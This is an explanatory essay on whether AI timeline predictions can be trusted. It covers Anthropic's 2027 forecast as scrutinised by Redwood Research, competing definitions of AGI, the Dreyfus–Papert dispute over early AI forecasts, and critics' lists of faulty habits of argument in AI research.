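# Does the debate over machine intelligence follow its own rules of argument, and can its predictions be trusted?

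## What does it mean to say the AI debate has its own rules of argument?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the field began in the 1950s, many of its researchers have expected it to produce human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and a good number have predicted when it will arrive. Critics have objected for almost as long, some of them only to the dates. Others, starting with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s, make the broader complaint that AI researchers reach their predictions by habits of argument that other sciences would not accept. These habits are norms of argument, which are shared and mostly unstated rules about what counts as a good reason, who has to prove what, and when the arguing can stop. Defenders of the field answer that the sceptics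 have unstated rules too, and have often been wrong about what machines would soon do.

The dispute is mostly about timeline predictions, that is, statements of when human-level AI will arrive. A real one shows where the trouble starts.

### Checking one prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company wrote in its online summary that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and listed four properties of such systems. They would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

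That is more specific than most predictions of the kind, and somebody who wants to know in 2027 whether Anthropic was right will still get stuck. A careful attempt to get unstuck is Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which the AI safety organisation published in November 2025. ("AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for something like human-level AI.)

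The prediction doesn't specify what work an AI "matching Nobel Prize winners" could do. Redwood Research inferred that powerful AI should be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, and to automate most remote scientific research at any given company and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction also gives no last day for "early 2027", so Redwood Research chose the start of July 2027 as the deadline and would count the prediction as false if AI systems obviously cannot do these things by then. Together, these two choices make a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true.

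The probability is also unclear. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in the formal submission Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Someone who put the chance at one in four could honestly write that, and the wording allows for any time in 2027. Redwood Research settled on roughly 50%. At 50%, a single miss proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen) will see half of such predictions fail.

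Readers therefore need earlier milestones, and Redwood Research found few. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI to write 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, though it called the facts complicated and the share of code a poor measure of useful output. It then worked out a schedule that Anthropic's prediction seemed to imply, with research engineers working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and about 5 times as fast by September 2026, and AI research fully automated by February 2027. Redwood Research itself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because that schedule required much faster progress than the measured trends showed.

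July 2027 hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the prediction yet. But an outsider had to supply nearly everything that makes it checkable, and Anthropic could fairly reject any part of that reconstruction. Even with a precise criterion, if a company keeps its best system in-house for some months, its employees will know the answer before the public does.

### What would count as human-level AI

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects about twenty published definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defines it as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems it was not designed or trained for.

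Surveys of researchers tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define this as machines that outperform humans at every task in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked and revised. They also cite an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which used the same label for machines that could do most human professions. Such differences in wording can move a survey's median predicted date by decades.

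A system trained on enormous records of bookkeeping, contracts, software and customer support might do all four better than professionals. If work of this kind makes up more than half of what the economy pays for, the system is AGI on OpenAI's definition. But if it needs ten thousand rounds to learn a card game with unfamiliar rules that a child learns in five, it fails Chollet's definition, and if it cannot fit a pipe, it also fails the "every task" definition. A second system might learn anything as quickly as a person does but start out knowing no trade. It would be AGI on Chollet's definition, but on OpenAI's only after somebody had trained it.

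When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that researchers date AGI's arrival years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could address almost any subject. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. More test scores for Astra would not settle the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Bach, because they mean different things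 by "general".

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. A definition can also be checkable without capturing what people mean by machine intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that figure, but an unremarkable product with a monopoly might reach it.

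Writers can make their claims about AGI clear without first agreeing on what the term means. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* opens by defining AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at the bulk of the intellectual work people do on computers, and concedes that this leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. It then judges that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, so a reader who dislikes the definition knows exactly what to reject.

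### Possible, by a date, or on a test

People who argue about human-level AI make three kinds of claim, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that human-level AI is possible. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, rested on a conjecture of this kind. As Nguyen recounts in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, the conjecture was that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The evidence is largely theoretical and concerns what computers can compute and whether brains do anything that computation cannot reproduce. A working machine would prove the conjecture, but a missed deadline could not refute it because it includes no date.

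A claim that human-level AI will come by a given date requires some idea of how far off the goal is and how fast the field is approaching it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Trends in computing power, investment and test results all bear on an estimate like his, as does his record with earlier ones. The weak point is the distance, since Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* that no metric existed for progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Without one, forecasters can see from rising trends that the field is advancing, but not how far it still has to go.

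The third kind of claim is that a machine will pass a named test by a given date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the standard example of a successful one. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. They had an accepted scale, thirty years of data on it and a human score to beat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that most other AI forecasts did badly because they lacked such a specific target.

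A forecast also needs to specify how the test will be run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for the same model. Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. A forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" that didn't name the harness would now be open to dispute. ARC Prize also warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Concluding that a model is human-level because it passed the test requires a further argument about what the test measures.

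Some predictions fall between the second kind and the third. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. Both milestones are far clearer than "AGI", but no company is likely to face exactly the choice that defines an Automated Coder, so somebody will have to judge what it would have preferred.

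People mix the three kinds in public arguments. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, a task most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Whether or not the proof holds, Musk and LeCun each drew a general conclusion from a single example, Musk from a reported success and LeCun from a missing ability.

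### What scientists ordinarily ask of a prediction

The gaps in Anthropic's prediction correspond to demands that a scientist would make in most fields:

- Defined terms, so that people who disagree about the outcome at least agree on what the outcome is.
- A resolution criterion, with a deadline and someone able to apply it.
- A stated mechanism or model. Another person should be able to change an assumption and see how the date moves.
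- Open data.
- Independent checking, ideally by people with nothing to gain from the answer.
- A record of past accuracy, long enough to show whether the forecaster's 70% means 70%.

No science meets all of these equally well. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rigor in AI* that disciplines differ in what evidence they consider sufficient, and Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, contrasts the proofs of mathematics with the experiments of the natural sciences. In his view, AI research does comparatively well on reproducibility, because researchers can copy code, data and models, although reimplementing a method often changes the result. He thinks the field does badly on theory. Deep learning, the method behind current systems, has few laws that hold far beyond the conditions in which researchers found them, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and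 the Moon's orbit.

Nguyen assesses research on existing systems, and a field could do that research well and still predict its own future badly. Physics is the wrong comparison for timeline predictions anyway, because nobody can rerun the next twenty years. Sarma and colleagues instead compare AI forecasting with climate modelling, intelligence forecasting and macroeconomic projection, where people also have to act on forecasts that no experiment can confirm beforehand. They still find AI forecasting immature by that more forgiving standard. It lacks the last two items on the list, which are resolved forecasts from which to measure calibration and independent validation of its influential models.

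### The charge, taken apart

The complaint about AI's rules of argument contains three claims, and critics tend to assert them in one breath:

1. The debate about human-level AI has norms of its own.
2. Those norms depart from ordinary scientific standards.
3. The departure makes the resulting predictions less credible.

The first claim is easy to accept. If Olteanu and colleagues are right, every research community has its own norms, many of them unstated. The second depends on which field the AI debate is compared with, and a critic who picks physics will reach a harsher judgment than one who picks economics. The third is about consequences, and describing how people argue is not enough to establish it.

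The first can easily be true while the third is false. Mathematicians won't accept a conjecture just because it holds in a billion checked cases. Few other sciences are so strict, but this strictness doesn't make people trust theorems less. The AI debate also has some demanding customs. The AI Futures Project publishes its members' personal estimates and says when they change, which few laboratory scientists are expected to do.

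Even a real departure from the standards may do no harm. Russell and Norvig extended a line on a graph without a theory of why chess programs would keep improving, and they got the year right. This is one case, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose because it succeeded, so it shows only that a forecast can be good without a mechanism. Forecasters can also follow the standards and still be wrong. If nobody can measure the distance to human-level AI, careful forecasters will miss along with careless ones, for reasons unrelated to their norms.

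The second claim could still plausibly lead to the third in more than one way. Olteanu and colleagues warn that research communities can become insular, with their own terminology and source texts, until it is hard to trace where a central claim came from. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that vague goals produce claims nobody can refute. A forecaster whose predictions cannot fail gets no correction from events, and so has little chance to improve. If this happens in AI, errors in the dated predictions should tend to fall in the same direction and not shrink with practice. The predicted dates could tend to be too early or, if the sceptics' norms are at fault, too late.

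## What did the Dreyfus dispute show about how each side argued?

Both sides made errors in the first large quarrel over AI's predictions. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered in 1965 that programs like theirs were close to their limit, and within about two years a chess program had beaten him. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the same university, then set out to show that Dreyfus didn't understand computers. All of them wrote down their reasons, so a reader can still work out where each went wrong.

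### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions, which Simon had first read out on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Within ten years:

- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
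- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like production schedules, dealt with problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known method. Simon and Newell wanted computers to handle the rest, such as how an executive should word a sick-leave policy. They used heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options without guaranteeing a solution.

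Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the evidence Simon offered. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and then listed them. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. One designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a judge Simon trusted had called aesthetically interesting. From this Simon concluded that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The list shows that somebody had made a start in most of the areas he made predictions about. He based his ten-year timescale on the speed of recent research, but gave no figure for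 that speed.

Simon's chess prediction did not come true until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. By then, computing power had doubled many times since Simon made the prediction. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a post on a blog about military procurement, counts chess as the only one of the four predictions to have come true.

The psychology prediction clearly missed its date. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach, and found that as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 the centre's computer ran for about 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely adopted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers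 reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. The prediction's phrase "qualitative statements" about programs is also loose enough to cover a good deal of psychology that no one had programmed.

The music prediction is the hardest to assess because Simon named no critics and set no standard. A generous reader could say that approval from one judge of the ILLIAC's music had nearly fulfilled the prediction before Simon made it. The theorem prediction is similarly vague, because mathematicians disagree about which theorems are important.

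When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for the source of the chess prediction, Simon answered that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He could call them successful only by judging the direction of progress and treating the date as a detail, although all four included the words "within ten years".

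The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected straight away to Simon and Newell's claims. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions, since a single working machine can refute one. Bellman also thought it irresponsible to call machines thinking, learning or creative without carefully defining the words. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. This made their claim clear, but also much too broad for their list of programs to support.

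### Early success, then stagnation

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's predictions with the results so far. He found that researchers in several parts of the field had followed the same pattern. They had an early, dramatic success, announced that much more was coming, and then got stuck.

In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Their theorem-prover had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic, but Hao Wang's program then proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program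 for school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

Translation was the most expensive case. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. By the end, no program could reliably choose the right word from context. Dreyfus quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself. Bar-Hillel thought the first researchers had solved many problems quickly and inferred that a working system was close, but the problems they had solved were the easy ones.

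So far, Dreyfus's argument is a fair record of failed forecasts, though he admitted that pattern recognition was an exception because it had no simple early success. He then asked why researchers stayed so confident, and found two assumptions that he thought they never defended.

One assumption, which Dreyfus called associationist, holds that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps, like those of a digital computer. Newell and Simon tested their General Problem Solver, a program for logic puzzles, by comparing its steps with what a person said aloud while working on the same problem. If the program took a step that the person hadn't mentioned, they could suppose that the person had taken it unconsciously. Five discrepancies remained. They reported these honestly but still concluded that a definite set of laws governed the person's behaviour. Dreyfus replied that Galileo would not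 have got far with a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. Worse, when Newell and Simon later wrote of growing evidence that brains work in computer-like steps, the evidence seemed to consist of programs whose fit with human thinking depended on the same assumption. This criticism still holds up, partly because it doesn't depend on any view of what computers can do.

The other assumption was that intelligence forms a continuum, so a program that does a little is partway to a machine that does everything. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, wrote that nobody had produced any evidence or argument that an insurmountable obstacle lay on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist, equally sure that nobody had proved lead couldn't become gold. Feigenbaum and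 Feldman had also defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon.

The two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Feigenbaum and Feldman wanted proof that machine intelligence was impossible before they would doubt the goal. Dreyfus thought that people asking for time and money to pursue it should give some reason to believe they could achieve it.

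Dreyfus then tried to give the proof anyway. Newell and Simon had recorded the comments of a chess player who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the whole board, at the edge of the player's attention, had drawn him to the rook without his checking the pieces one by one. He called this ability fringe consciousness and added two more, telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones and tolerating ambiguity until the context resolves it. He claimed that a digital computer could do none of these because it needs every relevant fact in explicit form.

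Dreyfus therefore divided intelligent activity into four classes. He argued that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, including checkers, but could handle complex formal tasks such as chess "to only a small extent". He thought they could not handle everyday activity in situations without fixed rules, such as understanding ordinary language, and that real progress there would require a different kind of machine.

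Midway through his argument, Dreyfus wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and better programs would go. By the end, he was saying that the limit was near. In between, he had argued that a limit existed somewhere, but his only evidence that it was near was the disappointing results of the previous few years.

### Papert's reply

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an MIT memo marked as a draft, is very angry in tone. Some of the anger is entertaining, and the memo also contains several good arguments.

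Papert complained that Dreyfus took difficulties that Simon and Newell had reported for particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. For example, Dreyfus kept saying that computers could not cope with large amounts of information because searching long lists takes too long. Papert pointed out that nobody finds a telephone number by reading the directory from the first page. Alphabetical order makes the search faster, and programmers had cleverer methods.

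Papert also objected to the form of Dreyfus's questions. "Can computers play chess?" calls for a yes or no, but some computers could play chess to some degree. A more useful question is how well a given machine could play and how fast that was changing. Dreyfus drew conclusions about every digital computer from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade", without asking what a machine a million times larger might do. Papert overstated this slightly when he said that Dreyfus never considered computing capacity. Dreyfus mentions "newer and faster machines" once, though he doesn't develop the thought.

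Dreyfus seriously weakened his case by neglecting numbers. To explain why checkers was programmable and chess was not, he wrote that in checkers one can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. Papert gives seven as a plausible average number of legal moves. At that average, there are 7<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty moves, or about 80 quadrillion, and a computer examining one every microsecond would need some 2,500 years. If Dreyfus meant only that a program can sometimes follow a forced line that far, the same is true of chess. On either reading, the two games differ in degree rather than in kind.

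Papert found a related mistake in Dreyfus's argument about betting on horses. Dreyfus had said that any number of facts might matter to a race, including whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod. A computer cannot check them all, so it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But people at the races don't check them all either. Papert thought Dreyfus had proved that machines could not have infallible intelligence, then written as if he had shown that they could not have ordinary human intelligence.

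Papert was less convincing on stagnation. He reasonably pointed out that Dreyfus relied mostly on an anthology of early papers, and so was bound to see early successes and little after them. He also argued that AI was maturing as aviation had, when people who built whole aeroplanes gave way to specialists who solved technical problems, and that an outsider would mistake this change for stagnation. But researchers in a stagnant field may also retreat into technical problems. Results are needed to tell the two cases apart, and Papert had one for chess.

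### The chess game and the 1962 article

Papert said he arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, and that the program won easily. A computing newsletter printed the game under Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus had a case if his words are read literally. But he had used the weakness of existing chess programs as evidence of where the boundary for computers lay, and Papert saw that this left him two choices. If Dreyfus said that Greenblatt's program was not a significant development, his boundary lay beyond the level of most human players and did not threaten anyone's research. If he accepted that it was significant, his way of locating boundaries had failed. One game is not evidence about ordinary language,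 the kind of activity Dreyfus thought completely closed to digital computers. Papert, who plainly enjoyed telling the story, himself called it a debating point.

Dreyfus fared worse in the dispute over Simon's honesty. He had accused Simon of keeping silent about failures in chess and then, in an article of October 1962, of giving the impression that the prediction had almost come true. According to Papert, the article described a set of rules that people could follow to find checkmating combinations, not a computer program. Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy. Dreyfus complained that Simon mentioned but did not emphasise that the rules depended on continuous checks, but Papert found the point in four separate places in the article. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon said in print that the existing chess programs were mediocre, and Dreyfus himself quoted this a few pages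 after making his accusation.

Papert could be blind in the other direction. In a memo dated January 1968, he wrote that the field's leaders, and Simon in particular, could more easily be accused of *under*estimating what they had achieved and what robotics might become. Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer to become world chess champion had passed two months earlier, and no computer was close. Papert defended Simon's honesty well, but Simon's forecast, though honest, was thirty years out.

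### A proof that grew in the telling

The *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, is the theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles at its base are equal too. A common school proof adds a line from the top of the triangle to the base, but a shorter proof works without one. If AB equals AC in triangle ABC, we can compare the triangle with itself read in the other order, as ACB. Side AB matches side AC, the angle at A matches itself, and AC matches AB. Since two sides and the angle between them are equal, the triangles are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

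W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote in a review of *Computers and Thought* that Gelernter's program had discovered this proof after the greatest mathematicians had missed it for two thousand years. He said the discovery settled forever whether a machine can produce something new.

Papert tells a different story. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, Marvin Minsky, later his colleague at MIT, proposed some simple rules for a program that would prove geometry theorems. No such program existed yet, so people worked through the rules by hand, and were surprised and pleased when the short proof came out. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested a proof" became "a program generated a new proof", and then "a computer invented an elegant new proof". Gelernter later used Minsky's rules in his program, which proved harder theorems, but Papert says that Gelernter's papers never mention the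 *pons asinorum*. Papert was a friend of Minsky's, though he points to a version of the account that Minsky had published.

Dreyfus looked up the proof and found that historians attribute it to Pappus, around AD 300. If that is right, Ashby credited the wrong author and was wrong about the two thousand years. Dreyfus checked this well, and his finding removes the basis for Ashby's conclusion about machines and novelty.

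Dreyfus then made several mistakes of his own. He called the *pons asinorum* the first theorem in Euclidean geometry, although Ashby wrote in his review that the proof uses the proposition before it. He left out Ashby's remark that the proof was very simple, and presented Ashby as making a simple theorem sound important. He also accepted that Gelernter's machine had found the proof, which it probably had not, even though he listed Gelernter's paper in his bibliography. Later in the same essay, he used the proof as an example of his pattern of success and stagnation, describing it as an early success after which Gelernter's machine disappointed.

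In his correction, Papert at one point misquoted Ashby as calling the proof "bewilderingly simple". Ashby had called it "bewilderingly ingenious yet so simple" that it took about three lines, and Papert quoted him correctly about a page later. Papert also described Ashby's statement as a very mild claim, which is odd because it was meant to settle a question forever.

Nobody in the episode seems to have lied, but each writer passed on a version that suited what he already believed about machines and did not check the parts that helped him. A careful sceptic might also have asked whether the people who carried out the program's rules by hand had supplied a little judgement of their own without noticing, for instance about which triangles were worth comparing. Dreyfus worried about this kind of hidden human help in other programs, but he missed the chance to raise it here because he thought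 a computer had done the work.

### When a first step counts

Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for reasoning he saw in machine translation, and Dreyfus returned to it decades later. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the start of a continuous path to human-level AI. Dreyfus objected that calling something a "first step" already assumes there will be a successful last one. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. Later critics included the fallacy in their own lists of the field's bad habits.

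Based on their work in logic and chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence" to reach the problem-solving power they had in mind.

Extrapolating from early successes is often reasonable. Russell and Norvig's correct chess forecast was also an extrapolation, but they had a rating scale to work from. In 1957, Simon had only a few programs that played rudimentary chess, which gave him no basis for putting a date on his forecast.

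A scale for measuring progress is not enough if the remaining work gets harder. The translation researchers could have drawn an impressive graph of problems solved per year, but it would have misled them for the reason Bar-Hillel gave. They also needed some reason to think that the unsolved problems resembled the solved ones. Papert's favourite comparison, the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk, suggests that a small first success is also better evidence when it removes an obstacle that every later version would have had to face. The flight lasted twelve seconds and meant little as a distance record. But the Wrights had made an aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control, and Papert thought this mattered more than the time in the air.

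Extrapolation is reasonable when there is a measure that includes the goal, several results on that measure, and some reason to expect future progress to resemble past progress. A single success with no measure can justify more work on an approach, but it isn't enough to predict when the approach will reach the goal.

Dreyfus concluded too much from the fallacy when he said there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. We know that hills don't reach the sky because we know what hills and skies are, but nobody had comparable knowledge about intelligence. Even if a success doesn't guarantee the goal, it may still make the goal somewhat more likely. Dreyfus also made the same mistake in reverse when he took a few years of slow progress as a sign that machines were near the limit of what they could do. He saw the explosion in the number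 of possible chess positions as a difference in kind, but machines overcame it with more computing power and better programs.

### Dates, methods and limits

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon and Newell's dates. He had better evidence than they did because he was comparing forecasts with results, and his doubts about the chess championship did not depend on philosophy. But he also judged timing poorly. He expected significant developments in chess to require an entirely different kind of computer, and a digital computer beat him at the game within about two years.

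Dreyfus was more accurate about the methods of the time than Papert allowed. Most of the programs he attacked manipulated symbols according to rules written by a programmer, and he was right that such rules would not get far with everyday language. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a later essay with his brother Stuart, describes an early rival school that used statistics instead of logic and took the brain as its model. Today's systems for language and vision descend largely from that school. Engineers train networks on huge numbers of examples instead of writing rules for recognizing a face. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". Trained networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

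Papert's record on methods is mixed too. He expected a truly intelligent system to be very large, with far more knowledge than one programmer could give a machine of the period, and he thought money and talent would be the main barriers. Size did turn out to matter a great deal. But he dismissed people as romantics for hoping that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines, and they were closer to the eventual method than he was.

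Dreyfus conceded more about what computers could do in principle than his readers tended to notice. He accepted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate the physics of a brain, and dismissed this only as impossible in practice. His remaining argument was about information. A word's meaning depends on its context, and the context depends on the meanings of its words, so a programmer who has to fix every meaning in advance has no meaning to start from. The argument works against such a programmer, but not against a network that learns from examples and adjusts its representations of all the words in a passage together, since nobody fixes the meanings beforehand.

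Simon (1973) later denied that there was any real boundary between well-structured problems and the ill-structured problems of ordinary life, and saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process to solve the latter. Language models support him on the boundary but not obviously on the processes, because they owe little to the heuristic search that he and Newell had in mind. Neither Simon nor Papert proved that human-level AI is possible. Papert argued only that Dreyfus had given no good reason to think it impossible on a digital computer, and he was right about digital computers in general, as opposed to the programs of 1965.

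## Which habits of argument do critics find among AI researchers?

Papert could attribute much of Dreyfus's attack on AI to an outsider's ignorance of computers, but Drew McDermott, who criticized the field eight years after Papert's memo, was an AI researcher. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) described AI as always on the border of respectability and mocked the sloppy thinking that kept it there. He admitted to making the same mistakes. Ireson-Paine recounts, in an appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that one of McDermott's targets is the researcher who finds the faults in version I of a program and then acts as if that were the same as having written version II.

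Two later critics drew up lists. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, described seven errors in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* in October 2017. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described four fallacies, which she thought helped to explain why AI kept swinging between confident predictions and disappointment. The lists overlap, and most of what is on them fits under four habits of argument:

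| Habit | Mitchell's fallacies | Brooks's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A name counts as evidence of an ability | Wishful mnemonics | Suitcase words |
| One performance counts as proof of a general ability | Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence; easy things are easy and hard things are hard | Performance mistaken for competence |
| "Nothing forbids it" turns into "it is coming" | Intelligence is all in the brain | Exponentials |
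| The doubter has to prove it can't happen | | Imagining magic |

Brooks's other three errors fit more loosely because they concern the world around a technology. People overestimate its short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones, imagine it arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, and forget how slowly people replace old equipment. Brooks had seen factory computers still running a version of Windows from 1990.

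McDermott softened his criticism at the end by saying he had faith that people in other fields would, on inspection, turn out to have equally bad faults. Brooks and Mitchell give good examples of AI researchers arguing badly, but they don't ask whether economists or biologists do it less. The charge that AI departs from ordinary scientific standards needs that comparison.

### Names as evidence

McDermott's best-known example is a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Readers of the code, and above all the programmer, then assume that the loop understands something. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics (a mnemonic here is a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for). He advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding. The program runs identically under either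 name, so anyone who stops believing this after the change had no evidence for it.

Mitchell found the same habit forty-five years later. An IBM executive announced that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, described the point in a match when the program "thought" it would win. Mitchell also extended McDermott's idea from programs to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score them. One popular benchmark was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs overtook the human score on tests like this, Microsoft's model had, according to one headline, outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. But such benchmarks tested only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and a program could often score well by exploiting statistical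 patterns in the questions.

Brooks blamed a related kind of word, the "suitcase word", which was Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many meanings packed into it. His example was "learning", which covers both learning to use chopsticks and learning the tune of a new song. A researcher reports progress on one kind of learning, the press office drops the qualification, and readers imagine that the machine learns the way a person does.

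Researchers usually defend these words as shorthand. Engineers talk about computer memory without believing that a chip remembers as a person does, and the people who built AlphaGo knew that it had no thoughts about winning. Mitchell accepts that they knew, but argues that the words still mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. The headlines make it easy to believe that the public is misled, but she offers no measurement of the effect on experts.

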